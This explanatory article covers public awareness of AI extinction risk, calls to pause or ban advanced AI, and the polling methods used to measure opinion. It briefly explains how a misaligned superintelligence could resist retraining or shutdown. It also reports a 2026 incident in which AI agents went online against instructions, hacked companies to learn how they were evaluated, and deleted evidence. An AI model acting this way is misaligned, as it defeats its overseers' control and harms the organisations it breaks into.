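# What the public and decision-makers know about AI risk and calls to pause AI development

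## The calls to pause AI and what it means to be familiar with them

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Since 2023, AI researchers, company heads and politicians have written open letters, essays and bills that call for taking this risk seriously and, in some cases, for slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Pollsters, academics and advocacy groups have tried to find out how many people know about the risk and these proposals, and what they think of both. Their results can seem contradictory because their questions referred to different proposals and tested different kinds of knowledge.

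### The claim that AI could escape control

Engineers train modern AI systems on data and rewards rather than programming their behaviour line by line, then test the result. Training can leave a system with aims its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. While the system is less capable than the people around it, they can notice the problem and retrain it or switch it off. They might be unable to retrain or switch off a superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because it could foresee the attempt and work around it.

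The speed of AI development adds to the worry. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He warned that, if left unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

Worries about jobs, bias and misinformation involve AI that some person or firm is in charge of. An employer replaces staff with software, a bank relies on a skewed scoring model, or a propagandist floods a website with fake articles, and courts, voters or regulators can step in afterwards. If AI escaped control, nobody would be in charge of it, and it might be impossible to correct the mistake. Misuse, such as a terrorist designing a pathogen with AI's help, falls in between, because it could kill a great many people but a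 human still directs it. Amodei lists loss of control, misuse and economic disruption as separate risks.

The best-known texts combine these worries. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) contains consecutive questions about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us and the loss of control of civilisation. People can therefore remember the letter, or agree with it, because they worry about their jobs, and someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may never have thought about a machine escaping human control.

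### What each call asked for

Three terms recur in the debate. A pause is a temporary halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems. A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of development without stopping it. A ban on superintelligence prohibits building one kind of system, either permanently or until stated conditions are met, and may not restrict other AI.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, dated its open letter 22 March 2023. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols.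 The press took up the letter a week later, and Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March in a story with "6 month ban" in its web address. Two days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the organisers were not asking for a pause or ban on all AI research, or on the use of products already on the market.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, asked for much less. Its single sentence states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not ask anyone to pause, slow or prohibit anything, which may be why the heads of the leading labs could sign it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all did, as did the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

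On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which makes a stronger demand than its 2023 letter. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The prohibition has conditions instead of a time limit, and it targets a kind of system that nobody had built, whereas the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have stopped the next large model at every leading lab. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the new statement was "not a call for a temporary pause". However, *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), published by The Nation Thailand on the day of the statement's release, described it as "a pause".

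On 28 July 2026, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies released an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask for a slowdown. A CNN wire story the next day, which ABC11 ran as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described the letter as a request for one.

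Almost every later call refers to an incident from the same summer. OpenAI had set more than 1,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to work on extremely hard problems, and it meant to keep them off the internet. According to Bernie Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, the agents got online anyway, sent each other tens of thousands of messages, broke into another company's computers to learn how OpenAI was evaluating them, and then hacked OpenAI. They also deleted evidence. The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, adds that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that a similar swarm with greater abilities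 could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, published his text on 3 September 2026. He demanded an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Walker called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. On 23 September, he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled the bill. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The pause would last until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Because Sanders's ban is permanent, it is stricter than the prohibition in the 2025 statement. He repeated both demands in a Senate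 speech around the start of December, which Giella covered in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

Between Sanders's announcement and his bill, the companies' own leaders spoke up. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two firms of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his essay. He asked companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

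Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

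Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after publication. Altman agreed at half past twelve that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote at seven in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. These were short social media posts, and none committed a company to a particular speed. Altman soon added that progress would stay rapid, only slower than it otherwise could be, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

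That Saturday's news did not mean that the AI companies wanted a pause. Amodei thought that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, when researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. By November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was proposing a law with speed limits on recursive self-improvement, but he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He had signed the statement on extinction too, and it is consistent to sign that statement, campaign for a slowdown and reject a pause.

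### Five levels of familiarity

A person could answer yes to "Have you heard of the calls to pause AI?" after reading the 2023 letter closely, after glimpsing a headline about Musk, or out of politeness to the interviewer. Researchers can measure at least five different things, and a survey can find that a large majority of people meet one measure and hardly anyone meets another.

The most demanding test is to ask an open question, such as what could cause humanity to die out, and measure the share of people who mention AI. This share, called unprompted awareness of the risk, shows what is already on people's minds. Discussing chatbots earlier in the interview would distort the result, because many more people would then think of AI.

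Recognition is easier. The interviewer shows a name or phrase, such as "superintelligence", and asks whether the respondent has heard of it. This measures claimed awareness, and some claims are false because people misremember, guess, or click through an online form without reading. Including a lure, an invented name, in the same list helps estimate how many claims are false. Suppose that 40% say they have heard of a real open letter and 15% say they have heard of one that does not exist. If people who do not know the real letter claim to know it at the same 15% rate, the share who truly recognise it is (40 − 15) / (100 − 15), or about 29%. The assumption is rough, since a lure can sound more or less plausible than the real letter, but the raw 40% is clearly too high.

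People can recognise a phrase without knowing what it means. Researchers can test understanding by asking people to explain the term in their own words or to pick the right description from several. For the 2023 letter, a good answer would say that the proposed pause was for a limited time and covered systems above a certain level of power. For superintelligence, it would have to go beyond "very clever AI". This is a hard standard, and several news reports on the calls would not have met it.

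Opinions are far easier to collect, because most people will give one when asked, even if they had never considered the matter. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. This shows how people respond to the idea when a pollster raises it, but not how many had encountered it before. A question that explains what superintelligence is and who fears it also gives respondents information and a reason to be concerned.

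People also differ in how much weight they give the issue. A voter may sincerely favour a ban on superintelligence and never think of it again, because rent and health care matter more to her. Researchers measure this by asking people to rank AI against other concerns or to name the most important problem facing the country. Politicians have reason to watch this measure closely, since an opinion puts little pressure on them if it doesn't affect how people vote.

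### How surveys turn answers into figures

Signature counts are a poor guide to what the public knows or thinks about these calls. The Future of Life Institute's web pages have shown two different totals for the superintelligence statement, 71,390 and 134,015. Even an exact count would not show what share of the public agrees, because only people who already cared went looking for the form. Survey researchers try to avoid this problem by sampling, which means questioning a small group chosen to resemble the whole population.

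In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a nearly complete list of the population, such as postal addresses, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. Because this is slow and expensive, many surveys instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of volunteers who joined a website to answer questions, usually for small payments. Such panels work tolerably well for many topics, but they may overstate awareness of AI, because people who fill in online surveys may spend more time online than their neighbours and so hear more about AI. Some also answer carelessly to collect the payment, which inflates the share who say yes when the true share is small.

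Neither kind of sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters apply weights, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. If 60% of respondents have a degree in a country where 40% of people do, the pollster counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a half. If 30% of the graduates and 10% of the non-graduates in this sample have heard of the 2023 letter, the unweighted result is 22% and the weighted result is 18%. Weighting can correct only for differences that the pollster has population figures for. If the volunteers at every educational level are unusually interested in technology, the 18% is still too high.

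The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from surveying a random sample. For a random sample of n people and a share p, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and a result of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way, meaning that in about 95 of 100 such samples, the true figure would lie within that distance of the result. For 250 respondents, such as the under-30s in the same survey, the margin doubles to 6.2 points. Weighting also widens it slightly, to 3.3 points for the full sample in the example above. The formula assumes random selection, so for an opt-in panel the published margin is at best an approximation. The margin never includes errors from a leading question or a misunderstood word.

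Change over time is harder to establish than a level at one time, because both surveys have sampling error. Two random samples of 1,000 need to differ by about 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, if the results are near 50%. A rise from 50% to 54% between August and October 2026 could therefore be due to chance, even though Amodei's essay and Sanders's bill came in between.

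## Tests of what Americans recall and recognise

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risk, has measured Americans' unprompted awareness of AI risk five times since December 2022. Each time, it asked about 300 adults to "list three events, in order of probability" that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, without mentioning AI. In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 7% of participants named AI. By the summer of 2026, 34% did.

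### Naming AI without a prompt

The observatory reads the answers and counts a person as aware if any of the three events is AI or something close to it. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" does not, so someone who writes "nuclear war, climate change, technology" is not counted as aware, even if they meant the same thing as someone who wrote "robots" instead. With 300 participants, each such decision moves the result by a third of a percentage point, and ten of them would move it by slightly more than the whole rise between April 2023 and April 2024.

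| Survey | Share naming AI | 95% margin, if the sample were random | Rise since the previous survey, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 points | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 points | 2.1 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 points | 1.1 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 points | 2.8 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 points | 2.7 |

Otto, who writes for the observatory, published the 24% result on 29 December 2025. The latest survey, which found 34%, has no exact date. The observatory wrote that it obtained that result "today", in a post that mentions "the rogue AI summer" and was online by 19 August 2026. The survey was therefore done before Sanders demanded a pause on 3 September and Amodei published his essay on 12 September, so neither can have contributed to the rise.

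If the participants in the latest survey were a random sample, the true figure would probably lie between 29% and 39%. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, is the margin of error divided by 1.96. It is 2.7 points for the summer survey and 2.5 for the December one. Chance errors in two separate samples partly cancel out, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.7² + 2.5²), or about 3.7 points. The 10-point rise since December is 2.7 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred pairs of surveys. The size of the rise is much less certain, and anything from 3 to 17 points would fit the data.

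The observatory also suggests, "somewhat more speculatively", that awareness is now growing faster than in the previous two years. There is good evidence that awareness rose in 2026, but not that the rise sped up. The share rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 1.25 points a month after that. Both rates depend on the December 2025 survey, so if that survey happened to come out a little low, the earlier rise would look too slow and the later one too fast. Allowing for this, the difference between the two rates is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily explain.

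The way the observatory recruits participants is a bigger problem than sampling error. It uses Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in studies for pay, and screens them only for living in the United States, being over 18 and speaking fluent English. It does not mention weighting the results. Online volunteers may know more about AI than most people, and a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2023 supports this concern. Among Americans who were online "almost constantly", 38% correctly answered all six questions about where people encounter AI in everyday life, compared with 6% of those who went online about once a day or less. The true national figure for unprompted awareness is therefore likely to be below 34%, by an unknown amount.

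The trend across surveys is more reliable than the level in any one of them. If Prolific's volunteers were always somewhat better informed than the public, every survey would overstate public knowledge by a similar amount, and comparing the surveys would remove much of that error. This reasoning would fail if the volunteers had changed, for instance because more of them now earn money by testing AI systems.

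It is also unclear what the answers mean. When the Existential Risk Observatory published *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that participants may know the claim about AI but think other disasters more likely. Otto accepted the point but doubted that it mattered, arguing that hardly anyone has three other serious worries about extinction. That reply is not very convincing, because the question requires three events whether or not people worry about them, and nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids all come to mind easily. Someone who knows about AI risk could name three of these and leave AI out.

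Having to fill three lines can also push the figure up. A person who is sure that humanity will survive may write "robots" on the last line after remembering a film. When Public First (2023), a British polling firm, surveyed 2,052 US adults in March of that year, 61% said they had watched *The Terminator*, in which a military AI tries to exterminate humanity. That is several times the share who named AI to the observatory a few months earlier, so most people who know the story do not think of it when asked about extinction. But some people who name AI may be thinking of the film, or of a government that lets software launch its missiles. The observatory's coding groups them with people who know the argument about losing control of AI.

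The observatory calls the method rough and does not consider the 34% "by itself" very meaningful. It reports that some participants do not take the questions seriously and that some answers contradict each other. It has also tried asking people for the probability of extinction, and many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even when they saw no existential risk from AI. Results from the two methods usually moved in the same direction over time, but the open question better separates people who already had the idea from people who are willing to put a figure on it.

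The 24% who put AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction were answering a question that made them think about the end of humanity, which people seldom do unasked. A person can name AI in that setting without having thought of it once in the past year. Another LessWrong reader overlooked this when arguing that the 24% was already a triumph and that the job of raising awareness was nearly finished.

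### How many people claim to know a name that does not exist

Recognition questions are easier to score than open ones, but they encourage people to claim knowledge they lack. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, has measured how much people overstate their familiarity with effective altruism, the movement that funded much of the early work on AI risk. For its Pulse survey, it questioned about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 and adjusted the results to match the population on age, sex, income, race, education, region and party. Jamie E and David_Moss published the findings that August in *Wave 2 of Pulse* (2025).

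Respondents first ticked the terms they had heard of on a list. An estimated 12% of US adults would tick "effective altruism". The list also included "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a phrase the researchers had made up, and 8% claimed to have heard of it. Correcting for false claims leaves (12 − 8) / (100 − 8), or about 4%, who truly recognise effective altruism.

The researchers then asked anyone who had ticked "effective altruism" whether they had at least a basic understanding of it, and asked those who said yes to explain it briefly in their own words. They discarded definitions copied or lightly reworded from websites and judged the rest by two standards. The strict standard required a clear reference to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or one's career, or to people or scandals associated with the movement. The looser standard also accepted vaguer allusions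 to those ideas. Between 1 and 2% of adults met the looser standard, and about 1% or slightly fewer met the strict one.

Out of every 1,000 adults, about 120 say they have heard of effective altruism, about 43 remain after the lure correction, and between 10 and 20 can explain it even loosely. More than four out of five people who say they have heard of it therefore fail the explanation test. Some of them may still have been telling the truth. They could have seen the term in a headline and forgotten, or never learned, what it means, and some surely knew but did not feel like typing. The share who have encountered the term is probably between the 1 to 2% who can explain it and the 12% who say they have heard of it, and most likely near the bottom of that range.

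The lure correction is shaky because a lure works well only if it is about as plausible as the real term. Only 5% of adults claimed to have heard of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. If Rethink Priorities subtracted the 8% who claimed to have heard of the lure, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", the result would be negative. The lure probably scored higher because it consists of ordinary words that people feel they must have met somewhere, whereas "longtermism" looks like jargon. "Effective giving" also consists of ordinary words. It scored 21%, and the researchers suspect that most of those people took the phrase literally.

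Respondents made far fewer false claims about recognising people's names. Only about 1 to 2% of adults claimed to know an invented person included in the survey. Recognition of the philosopher Nick Bostrom was indistinguishable from that rate, although he is famous among people who work on AI risk and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument about uncontrollable AI to a wider readership. Sam Altman reached 18%, or 16 to 17% after the correction for false claims. Slightly more people, 20%, recognised Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

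In spring 2025, 62% of adults had heard of OpenAI, up 7 points from the previous wave in July to September 2024. About as many had heard of Doctors Without Borders. Even if as many people falsely claimed to know OpenAI as claimed to know the made-up phrase, about 59% would actually recognise it. ChatGPT had made the company widely known, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, was still unknown to most Americans, so for most people his signature on the 2023 extinction statement would have carried weight only if someone explained who he was. These figures are more than a year and a half old, and Altman has often been in the news since.

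For two small organisations, Rethink Priorities used a multiple-choice question instead of asking for a written explanation. People who claimed to know Giving What We Can, which asks its members to pledge part of their income to charity, or 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had to pick out what the organisation did. This lowered the apparent awareness of both, which had been under 5%. Multiple choice is quicker to score than free text, but some people will guess correctly. If a question has four options and people who don't know the organisation guess at random, a quarter of them will be right. So if 60% of those who claim to know it answer correctly, the share who really know it is (60 − 25) / (100 − 25), or about 47%.

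Many phrases in the debate about pausing AI would inflate a recognition score because they sound familiar. "Superintelligence" is made of two familiar parts, and anybody could believe they had heard of an "open letter on artificial intelligence".

### How much Americans think they know about AI

General questions about AI produce much higher figures. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked members of a panel recruited by probability sampling how much they had heard, read or seen about AI. In February and March 2026, 78% of 1,330 adults answered at least "a moderate amount", as did 76% of 1,320 in June and July. The margin of error for each wave is about 3.5 points, so the two results are effectively the same.

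In June and July, 76% of respondents said they had heard at least "a moderate amount", but 43% had heard more than that. Only 5% had heard nothing. Adults under 30 had heard the most, with 89% reporting at least a moderate amount, compared with 69% of people aged 65 and over. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 53% had heard at least a moderate amount.

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of these people in both waves, and the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some respondents must have heard more about AI in the meantime, or paid less attention to it. But the overall result hardly changed, so much of the change in individual answers probably came from people who chose "a lot" in March and "a moderate amount" in July without any change in what they knew. Answers about how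 often people used AI were more consistent, at 0.66, presumably because it is easier to remember using a chatbot than to add up everything one has heard.

Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about knowledge instead of exposure and found similar stability over a longer period. In April 2025, 47% of adults felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 45% in March 2026. Over those eleven months, the share who had used AI to research topics that interested them rose from 37% to 51%. Many Americans had evidently begun to use AI without feeling that they understood it better. However, they became more willing to judge whether the people leading AI development represented their interests. The share who did not know enough to answer fell from 54% to 46%, and the share who felt unrepresented rose from 37% to 47%.

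These flat results can be reconciled with the observatory's steep rise because the two kinds of question measure different things. Almost everyone had heard of AI by early 2026, so the general figure had little room to grow, and a person who has heard a lot about homework and chatbots may only later connect AI with human extinction. The observatory's survey may also have taken place some weeks after Annenberg's second wave, which finished on 19 July, nine days before AI company employees released their letter on pacing.

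Self-ratings do seem to reflect some knowledge. Pew found that people who reported having heard more about AI generally scored higher on its six-question test. But self-ratings also differ between groups. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025, those under 55, especially men, were more likely to say they had a working or advanced knowledge of AI, while more than half of those aged 55 and over said they had only a basic understanding. Without a test, we can't tell how much of that gap is due to knowledge and how much to confidence. The institute also found that only about half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term effects on society with any regularity, though a majority were concerned about them.

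Careless answers can distort even the simplest of these measures. When Public First asked Americans in March 2023 how familiar they were with artificial intelligence, 51% said they could explain it, 40% said they had heard of it but could not explain it, and 7% said they had never heard of it. The share who had never heard of it was 14% among people aged 25 to 34 but only 3% among those aged 65 and over. It is hard to believe that young adults were almost five times as likely as pensioners never to have heard of AI four months after ChatGPT launched. More likely, some of them were clicking through an online form at random.

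The only large American surveys of how familiar people are with the debate's terms are old. On 3–6 April 2023, Morning Consult asked 2,203 adults how much they had seen, read or heard about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a human can (*National Tracking Poll #2304010*, 2023). 18% said "a lot" and 41% said "some", a total of 59%. The total was 41% for the "AI singularity", which Morning Consult defined as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence.

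These totals are almost certainly too high. Morning Consult explained each term in the question itself, so respondents who had never met the term could recognise the idea and answer yes, and the survey included no made-up term to show how many did. Two-thirds of the sample had not used any AI application in the past month, yet 47% of those non-users claimed to have heard a lot or some about AGI. Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* also reports that seven in ten adults believed the AI tools of the time were capable of achieving AGI, which is another reason to doubt the totals. Either most Americans had a very high opinion of the first version of GPT-4, or many of them took "capable of achieving" to mean "might lead to one day", or understood AGI as something far more modest than its definition.

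### Whether anyone has asked about the calls to pause

The same Morning Consult poll did not measure how many people had heard of the Future of Life Institute's letter, although the question would have been easy to add and the press had taken up the letter only five days before fieldwork began. In a later question, the pollsters told respondents that Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and other well-known people in technology had called for "a pause on AI innovation" until people could be confident that the risks were manageable. The wording left out the letter's six-month limit and the fact that the pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4.

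Rethink Priorities ran its own poll of 2,444 US adults on 14 April 2023. The questions covered only opinions and expectations, including views on regulation and on pausing some kinds of AI research, worry about AI's effects, and the perceived chance of extinction. None measured whether respondents had known about the letter before the poll.

Searches found no more recent poll that asked Americans whether they had heard of the 2023 letter, the 2025 statement on superintelligence or the September 2026 calls for a slowdown. One may exist, since pollsters often ask more questions than they mention in their press releases. The best-publicised polls of autumn 2026 concentrated on opinions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published that September, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, published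 in October by the Associated Press reporters Ortutay and Linley Sanders (2026), put the share who thought so at 64% of adults. The reporters mentioned that AI company leaders were calling for a slowdown, but gave no figure for how many respondents had heard about those calls.

One academic survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), used a question close to the missing one. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked people at a Harvard talk how much they had heard about the arguments for existential risk from AI. The talk was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote, and 89 people filled in matching forms before and after it. People who attend a talk about that book don't represent the public, but the question would work just as well in a national poll.

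Such a poll would not need to be very large. If 5% of Americans had truly heard of the superintelligence statement and 8% of the rest would falsely claim to have heard of it, then in a random sample of 1,000, about 12.6% would claim to know the statement and about 8% would claim to know an invented one. Those two figures would give an estimate of 5% for true awareness, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way. The estimate would be imprecise, but good enough to distinguish a statement that almost nobody had noticed from one that a quarter of the country knew.

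## Polls on slowing, pausing or banning AI

Most Americans support a pause in AI development when a pollster describes one to them, whether or not they had heard of the idea before. In national polls that asked only whether people supported or opposed a pause, between 51% and 72% supported it and at most 25% opposed it. But support drops sharply when people can choose strict safety rules instead. Some of the best-publicised figures also come from questions that made it easy to agree.

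### Whether AI is moving too fast

The least slanted questions ask whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. They give both complaints equal space and mention no experts or proposals. In February 2026, 63% of adults answered "too quickly" (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In March, Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works for Democrats, asked members of online panels about "the current pace at which artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing". YouGov (2026) asked its opt-in panel of adult citizens a similar question for The Economist in May. A Fox News poll, which Bevan covered on 3 February in *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026), asked registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC questioned a probability sample in late September,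 just after Amodei's essay and Sanders's bill (Ortutay and Sanders).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | by 3 February | registered voters | 60% | about 30% | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research | 11 March | 6,594 people | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
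| YouGov for The Economist | 9–11 May | adult citizens | 71% | – | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The share saying "too fast" was 63% in Pew's February poll and 64% in AP-NORC's September poll, but the two figures are hard to compare because 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% of Pew's respondents and 65% of AP-NORC's said "too fast". If Pew's unsure respondents would mostly have said "about right" when pressed, opinion hardly moved. If they would have split like the other respondents, the share saying "too fast" fell by about ten points over a summer of alarming news.

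Results also vary between polls by the same firm. Three weeks after finding 71%, YouGov asked a similar question, and 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly. That puts the national figure between 59% and 71%, probably around 65%. The difference is more likely due to chance and small changes in wording than to a change in opinion over three weeks.

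Two other polls found less concern about speed. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of 1,502 registered voters thought AI was moving too fast, and Digital Today mentions a Politico survey in which 44% did. A slight majority said in March 2026 that AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but people can be surprised by the pace and still be pleased with it.

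### Questions about slowing, pausing and banning

Pollsters who ask what should happen next describe the proposals in widely varying ways. The Axios Harris poll of May 2025 offered a choice between companies developing AI slowly and getting it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, and companies developing it quickly, even if that leads to mistakes. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) called the 77% who chose the slow option a "stunning stat". The result is less surprising given that respondents had to choose one option and the fast one was described as involving mistakes. A Fox News poll that December, covered in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), contrasted careful development to manage risks with rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

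CBS News found in September 2026 that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. The Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey, run by Bryson Gillette, let people support several approaches at once. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025), so at least a third must have supported both. Many of them may have understood "slow" and "pause" as two ways of asking for caution.

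Just Capital, a nonprofit that ranks companies on how responsibly they behave, asked about "pausing or slowing" AI to allow more careful evaluation of each new model (*People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). Because the question combined the two, some of the 72% who said yes may have wanted only a slowdown, although Just Capital describes half of them as people who "strongly support a pause".

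In *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, the survey firm Verasight asked about pausing systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about Senator Bernie Sanders's plan in the week after he announced it, Common Dreams reported in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Respondents had to give a single yes or no, so they could not express support for only the plan's temporary pause or only its permanent ban. The plan would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office.

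Polls about a ban go back to September 2023, when YouGov ran one for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. PC Gamer reported the result under the headline *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's survey separated permanent from conditional opposition. It found that 30% of adults thought nobody should ever develop "superhuman AI", its term for superintelligence, and about another 34% would allow it only once developers had confirmed it was safe and controllable. All 64% could have signed the institute's own statement on superintelligence, but only the 30% clearly shared Sanders's wish for a permanent ban. By June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) put support for a conditional ban much higher, at 82%, using an agree-or-disagree question.

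| Poll and sponsor | Date and sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slowing** | | | |
| Axios, with Harris | May 2025, 2,123 adults | Slow and right the first time, or fast with mistakes | 77% slow, 23% fast |
| Fox News, in Balara | December 2025, registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of China | about 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 adults | Slow, heavily regulated development | nearly three-quarters support |
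| **Pausing** | | | |
| Verasight, at its own expense | 30 July–4 August 2025, 1,509 adults | Temporary pause on systems that outperform humans at most tasks | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | as above | Immediate pause until safety is proven | just under two-thirds support |
| Just Capital | 18 August 2026, 1,000 adults | Pausing or slowing, to evaluate new models | 72% support |
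| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | published 9 September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| **Banning** | | | |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, in PC Gamer | September 2023, 1,118 voters | Regulation to prevent superintelligent AI | 63% support |
| Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | as above | Superhuman AI: never, or only once confirmed safe | 30% never, 64% for the two answers together |
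| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |

### How wording changes the answer

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about the Future of Life Institute's first letter. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause of at least six months on certain large AI systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". In response, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure. A random sample that large would have a margin of error of at most about 0.7 points, but a large sample doesn't correct for the effect of question wording. Another YouGov poll around the same time used three other wordings and found 58 to 61% in favour, and later in April Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour and 25% against.

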